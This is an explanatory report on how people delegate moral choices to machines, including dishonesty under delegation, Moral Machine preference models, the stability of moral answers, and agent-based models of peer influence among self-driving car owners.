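| Task | What the principal specifies | Who loses if she is selfish | Compared with acting in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering lottery tickets | an exact offer | the other player | fairer |
| Air conditioning | an exact setting | the other players | more cooperative |
| Die roll with rules | an exact report for each number | the researchers | less honest |
| Die roll with a goal | a general aim | the researchers | much less honest |

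Vague instructions could explain why honesty fell from 75% with rules to 15% with the dial, but not why it fell from 95% to 75%, because the rules were completely explicit. A participant who wanted ten sixes had to write "report 6" next to the numbers one to five. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected the drop to 75%, since they thought that spelling out a lie would feel about as bad as telling it.

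The idea that planning ahead always makes people behave better doesn't explain this result either. Writing a rule for every number is very similar to deciding how to answer every possible offer, as participants did in the 2018 experiment. Planning made people stricter about fairness in that experiment, but it was associated with more lying in this one.

One explanation is that planning ahead weakens the influence of whatever is most vivid at the moment of choice. In a hot car, the discomfort is most vivid, so a driver who plans ahead finds it easier to cooperate. In the die task, the money is equally attractive before and after the roll. The most vivid part is seeing a three and typing a six, which a participant who writes rules never has to do.

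The other explanation is *moral distance*, the separation a person feels from an act when someone or something else performs it. The program tells the lie, so she feels less like a liar. In the ticket game she has less to feel separated from, because a low offer is selfish but not deceitful.

A further experiment could separate the effect of planning from that of the machine by having participants write down in advance what they would report for each number, then report the rolls themselves. If honesty fell to 75%, planning would be responsible, and if it stayed at 95%, the machine would be. The 2018 experiment included such a comparison for unfair offers, but the four conditions in the first die study did not.

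### What a setting reveals about its owner

Suppose 100 people use the dial, and in person they would behave like the people who reported their own rolls. About 95 would be honest in person, but only 15 set the dial to accuracy. So at most 5 of the 85 who ask for at least some profit would have lied in person. A designer who took such a setting as a sign that the user would lie in person would be wrong at least 94% of the time. With explicit rules, the designer would still be wrong about at least 20 of the 25 people who asked for false reports.

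The setting does show what a user is willing to let a machine do when she is asked in that way. A designer who wants to know what she would do herself has to watch her do it or ask her about specific cases, and even her answers may be more flattering than her behaviour. People also misread written instructions. In the die study, independent readers judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, while the writers themselves classed 25% as dishonest. In the tax study, the researchers had to discard the instructions of 257 of the 993 participants as nonsensical, mostly because these people had misunderstood the task.

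Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid interfaces that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and that they always give people the option not to delegate. After trying all the options, 74% of participants in both the die study and the tax study said they would rather do such tasks themselves. Designers could also show users the exact reports before the program sends them, though someone would have to test whether this makes people more honest.

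These findings don't settle whether a personal agent should follow what its user does in person or what its user programs. Most people would probably rather be judged by what they did in person when the task was rolling a die, but by what they programmed, perhaps, when it was setting the air conditioning. A designer who always trusts behaviour over instructions would lose the more cooperative choice, and one who always trusts instructions would automate lies that most users wouldn't tell in person. Either way, the other people affected have no say unless the agent also considers their interests, as some location-sharing assistants are meant to.

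In a simulation of car owners, the way owners instruct their cars affects both their initial choices and the choices that spread among them. Participants in the tunnel scenario chose an exact outcome, which is closer to writing a rule than to turning a dial. If a manufacturer instead offered a dial from "protect everyone" to "protect me", the same owners might choose quite differently, and their neighbours would then copy choices that the dial had influenced.

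## The Moral Machine: models learned from people who answer alone

To avoid badly designed dials, a manufacturer could survey the public instead of asking owners. It could fit a model to people's answers about what cars should do in a dilemma and install that model in every car. Researchers have built such models from responses to the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. The respondents answered alone, and the models don't include social influence.

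### What respondents saw

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), each respondent sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. One shows what happens if the car stays on course, and the other shows what happens if it swerves. A different group of one to five characters dies in each. The respondent answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome she prefers.

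The characters came in 20 types, including girls, elderly men, doctors, homeless people, dogs and cats. The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and respondents could play as many sessions as they liked. Twelve of the 13 came from a pool of about 26 million, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

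The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents mostly wanted the car to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents chose to visit the site, so they don't represent any country's population.

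During a session, the respondent had no information about anyone else's choices. At the end, she saw a summary comparing her priorities with the average of all other users so far, which she could share with friends. Anyone who started a second session had therefore already seen other people's average priorities.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 respondents to build a system that could choose between outcomes for a car. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, or *features*, such as how many female doctors it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. They fitted a separate model to each respondent's answers, with one weight for each feature.

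The respondent's average *utility* for an outcome *x* is the sum of its features multiplied by her weights, written β · *x*. Her utility on any one occasion also includes some random variation, which follows a bell curve. The probability that she chooses *x* over another outcome *z* is then

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. If the two outcomes have equal average utility, *d* is 0 and she chooses each of them half the time. If *x* is ahead by 1, she chooses it 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make her actual answers most probable, by maximising the sum of log Φ(β · (*x* − *z*)) over all the pairs she judged, with *x* as the outcome she chose.

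Running over a million models in an emergency would take too long, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everybody's weights in advance. The car uses the average weights to compute the utility of each available outcome and picks the highest. They prove that this outcome also wins under a large class of voting rules applied to the averaged model. These rules treat all voters alike and all options alike, and never make an option lose because it gained support.

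Suppose a car can either swerve, sparing three adults who are crossing on red, or stay on course, sparing its two passengers, an adult and a child. The weights below are invented and apply to the people each outcome spares.

| | Per person | Extra per child | Extra per person crossing on red | Utility of swerving | Utility of staying | Chance of choosing to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 16% |
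| Ben | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 66% |
| Cleo | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Average weights | 0.63 | 0.33 | −0.13 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 46% |

Ana's utility for swerving is 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.6, and her utility for staying is 2 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6. Ben and Cleo both lean towards swerving, but the car stays on course because Ana's preference is stronger than theirs. To isolate the question of whether the averaging is fair, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) assumes that people can report their weights directly, which sets aside any errors in learning them.

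Those errors are probably large. The average respondent made only 14 choices, and there are 23 weights to estimate, so many sets of weights will usually fit her answers perfectly. In simulations with 20 artificial voters and only 10 features, Noothigattu and colleagues needed 100 answers per voter to find the right winner 92.4% of the time. They expect much of the error to cancel out in the average. They also mention a project with the charity 412 Food Rescue, in which many people answered up to 100 questions about who should receive donated food, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

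For the Moral Machine, Noothigattu and colleagues report that the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas. No people voted, so the figure supports the averaging but not the individual models. In the test, each model voted at random according to its probabilities. Ana, Ben and Cleo's models would vote to swerve 48% of the time on average, so the test would count staying as the correct answer even though two of the three models give swerving a probability above 50%.

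### Borrowing information from a group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to learn more from 13 answers. They first reduced the characters to 18 more abstract features, so that a girl and a boy, for example, both count as young. As before, an outcome's utility *u* is the sum of its features multiplied by the respondent's weights *w*. The probability that she chooses to swerve is

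P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)), where *U* = *u*(swerve) − *u*(stay).

This curve is a little flatter than the bell-curve version. With the weights in the table, Ana would swerve 27% of the time, Ben 60% and Cleo 57%.

The important difference is in where the weights come from. Kim and colleagues assume that each respondent's weights are a random draw from a distribution that belongs to her group, such as her country:

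*w* for respondent *i* ~ Normal(*w* for group *g*, Σ for group *g*).

The first term is the group's average weights. The second, Σ, describes how much members' weights differ and which weights tend to vary together, as those on infants and on pregnant women might. If none of a person's 13 answers involved a doctor, the model can still estimate her weight on doctors from those answers and from the rest of the group.

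To test this, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 respondents. They fitted the model to the first eight answers of up to 128 people at a time and predicted the remaining five. The predictions improved as the number of people grew. In a version with individual weights but no group, adding people made no difference, because each person's weights depended only on that person's answers.

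Later researchers have also used fixed weights. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes moral preferences by weights, as Kim and colleagues did, but treats each of 137 countries as a single voter with 24 weights. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also has one model per country, and cites an earlier finding that grouping people by country improves accuracy, "perhaps due to cultural similarities". Researchers now use the Moral Machine to evaluate language models as well. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each model's priorities on the nine factors are from the human averages.

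### Where other people drop out

In Kim and colleagues' model, the probability of everyone's answers, given everyone's weights, is a simple product:

P(all answers | all weights) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ P(answer of *i* to dilemma *t* | weights of *i*, dilemma *t*).

Each factor contains one person's answer, her own weights and the dilemma. Nobody else's answer appears, so once we know a respondent's weights, learning what her neighbours chose doesn't change our prediction for her. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. The weights also don't change over time, so she has the same ones before and after she hears from anybody. The model of Noothigattu and colleagues also has both properties.

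The group distribution describes similarity between people, which is easy to mistake for social influence. Kim and colleagues draw on a theory in which people learn moral principles by observing and interacting with others, but their equations describe only the similarity that such learning might produce. They call the group's average weights its "group norm", but an average is not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the people in the model have no expectations of one another.

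Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 99 Danish respondents as an illustration. Suppose someone had secretly changed the answers of 98 of them. The estimate of the last respondent's weights would change, because it depends partly on the others' answers, but her actual weights would not. If she had instead seen the 98 false answers before choosing, she might well have changed her mind, and the model cannot represent that.

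A manufacturer could use one respondent's weights to run a personal agent for her, while the average weights serve a whole population rather than any one person. Neither result is an agent-based model, because the people it represents don't interact.

### Tradition, data and computing

This omission comes partly from the trolley problem. Philosophers used it to isolate what matters in a choice, such as the number of lives at stake or the difference between killing and letting die, and onlookers would have complicated that. The Moral Machine uses the same format, with each person judging alone. That history doesn't justify leaving other people out of a model of what people will choose. Psychologists have since added majority opinions to trolley dilemmas, and people's answers changed.

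A better excuse is that the respondents answered alone. If a survey doesn't record what people knew about others' choices, no statistical method can recover how they would have responded to that knowledge. The summaries shown after each session don't solve this, because everyone who finished a session saw one, so there is no uninformed group to compare with. If respondents moved towards the average in their second session, the summary might not be the reason. Somebody whose first 13 answers happened to be extreme would probably look more typical the next time even if she had ignored it.

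The researchers could have run the largest conformity experiment ever by showing a random half of the website's visitors, before they answered, what others had chosen. In any case, respondents were isolated only while they answered, and many of their opinions presumably came from families, schools and friends.

Tractability was a real concern. Noothigattu and colleagues chose a linear utility partly because it made fitting 1.3 million models feasible, and Awad and colleagues left out uncertainty about who would die to keep the project manageable. But fitting one more weight, on the share of other people who chose each outcome, would be about as easy if the survey had recorded what respondents saw of those choices. Prediction would be harder, because a modeller would need to know who sees whose choices and in what order people choose, and could no longer work out the result from an average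 of everybody's weights alone.

### Influence, similarity and shared circumstances

Another obstacle is the *reflection problem*, which the economist Charles Manski described in 1993. Members of a group often behave alike, perhaps because they influence one another, because similar people belong to the same group, or because they live in the same circumstances. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how mirrors work and sees a person and her reflection move together can't tell which one moves the other.

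In the Moral Machine data, Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries with similar preferences, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. Respondents from countries with a stronger rule of law were harsher towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. This may be because they copied one another's disapproval, inherited similar values, or live where the police fine jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues say they don't try to identify the mechanism.

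A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Suppose each person's severity towards jaywalkers is

severity = *b* × (average severity in her country) + *c* × (strictness of the police),

plus a personal difference that averages out to zero. Here *b* is peer influence and *c* is the direct effect of the police. Taking the average of both sides and rearranging gives

average severity = *c* / (1 − *b*) × (strictness of the police).

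Comparing countries reveals only the combination *c* / (1 − *b*). A value of 0.4 could mean no peer influence and a police effect of 0.4, or a peer influence of 0.5 and a police effect of 0.2. Both fit perfectly, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

The difference matters when somebody intervenes. Suppose a road-safety campaign makes each person 10 points more severe before she takes account of anyone else. Without peer influence, the average rises by 10 points. With a *b* of 0.5, people also respond to one another's new severity, and the average ends up 20 points higher.

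Manski's problem is a good reason not to estimate influence from the Moral Machine's country data, but it doesn't justify setting influence to zero, because zero is also a guess about *b* that the same data can't support. Experimenters can avoid the problem by randomly assigning what each participant learns about the others, as de Melo and colleagues did in their fourth tunnel experiment.

### Are other people's choices moral reasons?

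Some people would leave peer influence out of these models on principle. Setting your car to hit pedestrians isn't right just because all your neighbours do it. On this view, a machine that makes moral choices should learn what people think when nobody is pressuring them.

A simulation of what car owners will do has to include whatever affects their choices, whether or not it is a good reason for them. This objection is therefore weak against modelling influence in a simulation. It is much stronger against a personal agent that would copy its user's conformity, since she might not want the car to repeat a choice she made only to fit in.

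Even there, it goes too far, because other people's judgements can be evidence about what is right. If someone as well informed and careful as you disagrees with you about a dilemma, one of you has probably made a mistake, and it may be you. Noothigattu and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend averaging, quoting an argument by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". If that is a good reason to base a car's decisions on the judgements of a million people, it is hard to see why a respondent who learned of those judgements should ignore them.

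If a dilemma has a right answer and each of 11 people independently finds it 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so each person would do better to adopt the majority's answer than to keep their own. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If a shared prejudice makes each person right only 40% of the time, but they still answer independently, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

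This calculation also provides the best argument for questioning people alone, which is that their answers are better evidence if they haven't copied each other. A researcher could collect independent answers first, then show people the results and record whether they change their minds. She would also have to ask people what they think is right, since their own settings may not show it. All of this assumes that moral questions have right and wrong answers. Someone who rejects that assumption has less reason to treat a majority as evidence.

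### How stable the answers are

Even when people answer alone, their answers depend on how and when researchers ask. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted the Moral Machine's pictures to a dilemma with one pedestrian and one passenger. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Half had five seconds to answer and half had 30.

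| Participants | Share who sacrificed the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Imagined being the pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Imagined being an observer | 30.7% |
| Imagined being the passenger | 32.4% |
| Had five seconds | 21.5% |
| Had 30 seconds | 36.5% |

Time pressure had a large effect, which appeared again in the next three studies. The figures for the first study need some caution because Frank and colleagues excluded 198 of the 807 participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group, which may have left different kinds of people in each group. The gap between passengers and pedestrians was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). It was also significant in the next three studies, and in the two after that it was in the same direction but not significant. The Moral Machine set no time limit and didn't ask respondents to imagine being in the car, so its averages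 may not match the choices of hurried people or of passengers.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when they face the same moral choice again. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, in shuffled order so that participants would be less likely to notice. In the larger study, with 52 participants analysed, people departed from their own most frequent answer less than 1% of the time in the easy cases and 12% to 14% of the time in the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time for all six pairs.

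Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal utilities. A model with fixed weights predicts this, since the probability of choosing either option approaches 50% as the utilities get closer. Inconsistent answers alone therefore don't show that anyone's values changed.

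*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fits a separate model to each session. The models' predictions overlapped less over time, which wouldn't happen if participants' weights were constant and their answers varied only through random error. Some participants came to use simpler rules that considered fewer factors. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, the trained models' error also grew over time, so a personal agent that asked them only once would become steadily less accurate.

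Thinking aloud can have a similar effect. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them reversed their position on whether it matters that a patient has dependents, just because the interviewer asked for their reasons.

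People made all of these changes without any influence from peers. A simulation in which people change their minds only when they meet disagreement would therefore overstate the neighbours' influence, because it would include changes that would have happened anyway. To measure influence, experimenters need a comparison group that answers twice and hears nothing in between. Kidney choices also seem open to outside influence, since Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgements varied with the nature and source of the feedback people received.

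### Later models of context and of individuals

Some of the same researchers have since studied cutting in line instead of runaway vehicles. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked people when cutting in line is acceptable. They represented the answers as a network in which a preference can depend on the situation, just as someone might prefer red wine only if there is meat. The network predicted participants' judgements better than most of the standard machine-learning methods the researchers tried.

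This account includes other people only hypothetically, through the question "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" A person can answer this question without knowing what anyone else does, and the answer would be the same in a town where everybody queues as in one where nobody does. The model therefore includes the circumstances of a decision but not the influence of peers.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) adds relationships, which the Moral Machine left out, but tests language models instead of people. When asked what is right, the models favoured fairness. When asked what humans would do, they predicted more loyalty to people close to them. The models' own decisions matched their judgements of what is right. Using such a model to simulate people would therefore produce different behaviour depending on which question it was asked.

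In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about models of individual people, which is that they can manipulate moral choices. They took 600 everyday dilemmas from an existing collection and had 200 participants each answer 300 yes-or-no questions, ten of which had obvious answers to check attention. They trained a small language model, BERT, on the group's answers, then made a copy for each participant and trained it further on that participant's answers. Deng and colleagues call the copies "proxy agents", but the copies don't act on anyone's behalf, so this report calls them simulated people.

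The copies predicted their own participants' choices 63.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the group model. The gain is small given about 200 answers per person, and 63.4% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

For the supposed manipulation, Deng and colleagues picked questions on which the copies of two participants predicted different answers. They then asked both participants these questions. For comparison, they also used questions picked by a model without the individual training.

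| | Picked by the individual models | Picked by the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The two participants disagreed | 43% | 37% |
| Of those disagreements, each person chose as predicted | 77% | 48% |
| Both disagreed and chose as predicted, out of all trials | about 33% | about 18% |

The last row is the product of the first two. It suggests that the individual models had learned real differences between people, although even the questions selected using them produced agreement more often than disagreement.

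Deng and colleagues describe this as inducing divergence, but the participants saw only the questions, not a prediction, an argument or another person's answer. Asking people about a topic they already disagree on can expose the disagreement without changing anyone's opinion. Whoever picks the questions still has some power, because they can make a group look more divided than it is. To test whether the models can change a moral choice, Deng and colleagues would have to ask participants the same question twice and show some of them a proxy's answer in between.

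## A simulated town of car owners: four rules for peer influence

The models fitted to the Moral Machine leave out other people's choices. An agent-based model can include them, but the modeller has to state exactly how an owner responds to the choices she sees. Researchers who study social influence often use one of four rules, which lead to quite different predictions.

We can compare the four rules in a simulated town of 1,000 people who each own a self-driving car. Every owner sets her car to hit either the wall or the pedestrians in the tunnel dilemma. Once a month, all the owners learn something about the others and reconsider at the same time. The town was invented for this report, and its only data on real behaviour are two numbers from the fourth tunnel experiment.

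| Rule | What an owner sees | What she updates | What happens to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic choice | the share of others who chose the wall | her chance of choosing the wall | one stable share, or two with tipping between them if influence is strong |
| Thresholds | the share of others who chose the wall | her setting, once the share reaches her threshold | a cascade that spreads or stalls |
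| Averaging | other owners' opinions | her own opinion | consensus |
| Bounded confidence | other owners' opinions, if they are close to hers | her own opinion | consensus or a split into camps |

### Rule 1: a chance that rises with the share

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, study logistic models of choice that include a desire to conform. A simple version for the town uses *p*, the share of owners who chose the wall last month. This month, each owner chooses the wall with probability

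next *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bp*))).

The number *a* determines how often owners choose the wall when nobody else does, and *b* is the strength of peer influence. In a large town, the new share of owners who choose the wall will be very close to the probability given by the formula. The formula is the same curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data, with an added term for peer influence.

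The tunnel experiment gives rough values for *a* and *b*. According to Blumenthal, about 30% of participants chose the wall in one group and 50% in the other. Averaged over the three scenarios, the first group read that 20% of earlier participants had chosen the wall, and the second group read that 70% had. Blumenthal doesn't say whether the 30% and 50% are also averages, so matching them with 20% and 70% is an assumption. It gives two equations:

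- *a* + 0.2*b* = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85
- *a* + 0.7*b* = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

The solution is *b* ≈ 1.69 and *a* ≈ −1.19. With these values, the town ends up in the same place wherever it starts:

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the wall, low start | 20% | 30% | 34% | 35% | 36% | 36% |
| Share choosing the wall, high start | 70% | 50% | 42% | 38% | 37% | 36% |

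Peer influence still matters in this town because it magnifies any outside push. When the share rises by one point, the next month's share rises by *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*) points, which is about 0.39 at the resting share of 36%. Suppose a safety campaign makes every owner one percentage point more likely to choose the wall. Peer influence then adds 0.39 of a point the next month, 0.15 the month after, and so on. The total rise is 1 / (1 − 0.39), or about 1.6 points. Economists call this factor the *social multiplier*.

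Stronger influence can give the town two stable shares. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is at most a quarter, so the response to an extra point is at most *b* / 4. If *b* is below 4, every response is smaller than the change that caused it, and two towns with different starting shares always move closer together. They can settle at different shares only if *b* is above 4 and *a* is in the right range. Brock and Durlauf's model likewise has several equilibria only when social interactions are strong enough.

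With *a* = −2.5 and *b* = 5, for example, a town that starts below 50% settles near 14.5%, and one that starts above 50% settles near 85.5%. Suppose a campaign in the first town raises *a* to −2.3. Without peer influence, this would only raise an owner's chance of choosing the wall from 14.5% to about 17%. With peer influence, the share choosing the wall keeps rising, passes 50% in month 23 and ends near 90%. If the campaign stops after month 23, the town settles at 85.5%. If it stops in month 20, with the share at 42%, the town returns to 14.5% and the campaign appears to have failed.

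In the town fitted to the experiment, a campaign of the same strength would raise the share from 36% to 44%, and the gain would disappear once the campaign ended. That town is far from tipping. If *b* had been 4 and the first group had still chosen the wall 30% of the time, the second group would have chosen it 76% of the time instead of 50%.

Even under strong influence, the outcome depends on whom each owner sees. Suppose the town with *b* = 5 has two neighbourhoods of equal size, one that mostly chooses the wall and one that mostly doesn't. If 5% of the owners each person sees live in the other neighbourhood, the shares choosing the wall can stay at 22% and 78% indefinitely. At 10%, this split can't last, and the whole town moves to a single share, either low or high. A survey of the whole divided town would show that half the owners chose the wall, although neither neighbourhood is close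 to half.

### Rule 2: personal thresholds

Under the logistic rule, all owners have the same chance of choosing the wall. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, instead lets people differ and removes the chance. Each person has a *threshold*, which is the share of the group she has to see act before she joins in. If *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r* is the share who have already joined, then

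next *r* = *F*(*r*).

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins because one person has acted, the third joins because two have, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Then he replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join after only one person has acted. Although the two crowds differ by only one person, newspapers would probably describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

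Small changes in thresholds can also have large effects in less artificial groups. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increases the spread, the number of rioters grows slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2, although the average threshold hasn't changed. The outcome can also depend on chance. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about half of the random crowds of 100 drawn from it will produce either no rioters or just one.

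A manufacturer that knew the average threshold in a town of car owners would therefore know little about what the owners would do. It would also need to know where the thresholds came from. Granovetter assumes that people are rational, and that a person's threshold is the point where the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. In the four-owner points game, choosing the wall always loses an owner 4 points, whatever the others do, so a purely self-interested owner has no such threshold. Thresholds in the tunnel would have to come from something else, such as a wish to return a favour or to fit in.

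The tunnel experiment looks different when we interpret its results as thresholds. About 30% of owners would have thresholds of 20% or lower, another 20% would have thresholds between 20% and 70%, and the remaining half would need to see more than 70% or would never choose the wall. We don't know how the middle group's thresholds are distributed, and this could change the result:

- If they are spread evenly, the town settles near 37%, almost the same as under the logistic rule.
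- If they are all 40%, a town that starts at 30% stays there, because nobody in the middle group ever sees enough others. A town that starts at 50% also stays where it is.

(This assumes owners go back to the pedestrian setting when the share falls below their threshold.) The same two numbers from the experiment are therefore compatible with a town that can tip.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, combine thresholds with chance. A person with threshold *T* who sees that a share *L* of the group has acted joins with probability

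1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *T* and *L* are percentages and a larger *m* means less randomness. The fitted town is a special case in which every owner has a threshold of 70% and *m* is about 0.017. Macy and Evtushenko mostly used 0.1 and 0.2, so the fitted owners are far more erratic than theirs.

Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in people's decisions made a crowd easier to predict. In Granovetter's second crowd, somebody with a threshold of 2 never acts after seeing only one rioter. With *m* = 0.2, she acts 45% of the time, so the gap in thresholds that stopped the riot no longer reliably stops it. Randomness can also start a cascade in a group where nobody is willing to go first.

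Friendships can have a large effect in threshold models. Granovetter considers someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If everyone counts equally, she stays out. But if she knows 20 of them, 15 of those friends are rioting, and friends count twice as much as strangers, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships can also stop a riot. Granovetter's colleague simulated friendship networks in the original crowd, where everyone riots if all count equally. In most versions, the most common result was a single rioter.

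### Rule 3: averaging opinions

Both rules so far have owners choose between two settings. But many moral opinions are a matter of degree. In the third tunnel experiment, for example, participants could use a slider to set the risk to pedestrians above which the car should hit the wall. Owners who discuss such a cut-off can move their own part of the way towards each other's.

In a model from 1974 by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions she listens to, possibly including her own. The weights never change. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give an example with three people, who could be three owners called Dora, Emil and Farah. Dora gives equal weight to Emil and Farah. Emil simply adopts Dora's last opinion, and Farah adopts Emil's. Suppose their cut-offs start at 10%, 50%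 and 90%:

| Month | Dora | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Eventually | 42 | 42 | 42 |

They agree on 42 instead of the average of their starting opinions, which is 50, because they don't have equal influence. In this model, a person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her. Only Emil listens to Dora, and he listens to nobody else, so she has as much influence as he does. Farah gets half of Dora's attention, so she has half of Dora's influence. Dora and Emil therefore each have 2/5 of the total influence and Farah has 1/5, which makes the final opinion 2/5 × 10 + 2/5 × 50 + 1/5 × 90 = 42.

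Averaging leads to consensus under two conditions. Everyone must be able to influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and the opinions must not get caught in a cycle. If Farah copied Dora instead of Emil, Dora's opinion would alternate between 10 and 70 forever, and the other two would always be one month behind her. One owner who gives some weight to her own previous opinion is enough to prevent this. Most people presumably do, so the cycle has little practical importance.

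When listening is mutual and people weight everyone they listen to equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they listen to. Suppose one popular owner talks to four others, who don't talk to each other, and all five also count their own opinion. The popular owner listens to five opinions and each of the others to two, so she has 5/13 of the influence and they have 2/13 each. If she starts at 90 and the others at 40, they all end up near 59, while a simple average would be 50. Golub and Jackson consider a growing society in which everyone starts with an independent, unbiased guess at a true answer. They show that the society converges on the truth only if the most influential person's share of the influence shrinks towards zero.

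This rule never produces tipping, since a small change in someone's opinion changes the final opinion by only a fraction of that amount. It also never produces lasting disagreement in a connected town, which is hard to believe for moral questions. Golub and Jackson call the model a "useful and tractable first approximation" and acknowledge that its fixed weights are rigid. Someone appalled by a neighbour's opinion would probably stop listening to him.

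### Rule 4: ignoring distant opinions

*Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) analyses a model in which each person averages her own opinion with those within a certain distance of it and ignores the rest. The set of people she listens to changes as opinions move. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) notes that Deffuant and colleagues independently presented a model based on the same idea in 2000. In their version, people meet in pairs.

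An example with five owners, whose cut-offs are 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90, shows how the rule works. If they listen only to opinions within 20 points of their own, the town splits permanently into three camps after one month: the first two owners settle on 17.5, the last two settle on 82.5, and the owner at 50 stays there because nobody else is within range. If they listen to opinions within 30 points, the owner at 50 gradually draws both sides towards the middle, and all five agree on 50 after five months.

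Consensus depends on the moderate owner. Without her, the other four split into camps at 17.5 and 82.5, even if they listen to opinions up to 30 points away. Under simple averaging, removing one of the five owners would shift the consensus only a little.

Under this rule, influence makes each camp uniform, so a researcher who sees two camps in a real town can't rule out that the residents influence each other.

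### Influence that works better in one direction

All these rules treat movement towards the wall and away from it alike, but people may not. Bostyn and Roets found that participants in trolley dilemmas followed deontological majorities and largely ignored consequentialist ones. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in the tunnel. If it does, a simple way to add this to the logistic rule is to assume that owners respond normally to pedestrian majorities but treat any wall majority as an even split.

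In the town with *a* = −2.5 and *b* = 5, this eliminates the high outcome. A town that starts at 85% drops to about 50% the next month. Eventually, a few more owners than usual happen to choose the pedestrians, and their majority brings the town down to 14.5%.

In the fitted town, the assumption has the opposite effect. We have to estimate *a* and *b* again under the changed rule, because participants who heard that 70% chose the wall now count as having seen an even split. The new values are *b* ≈ 2.8 and *a* ≈ −1.4. With these values, half the owners choose the wall when they see an even split, so 50% is a resting point, and the town settles there instead of at 36%. The assumption weakens the influence of wall majorities, but it also changes our estimates from the experiment, and the model therefore predicts that more owners will choose the wall.

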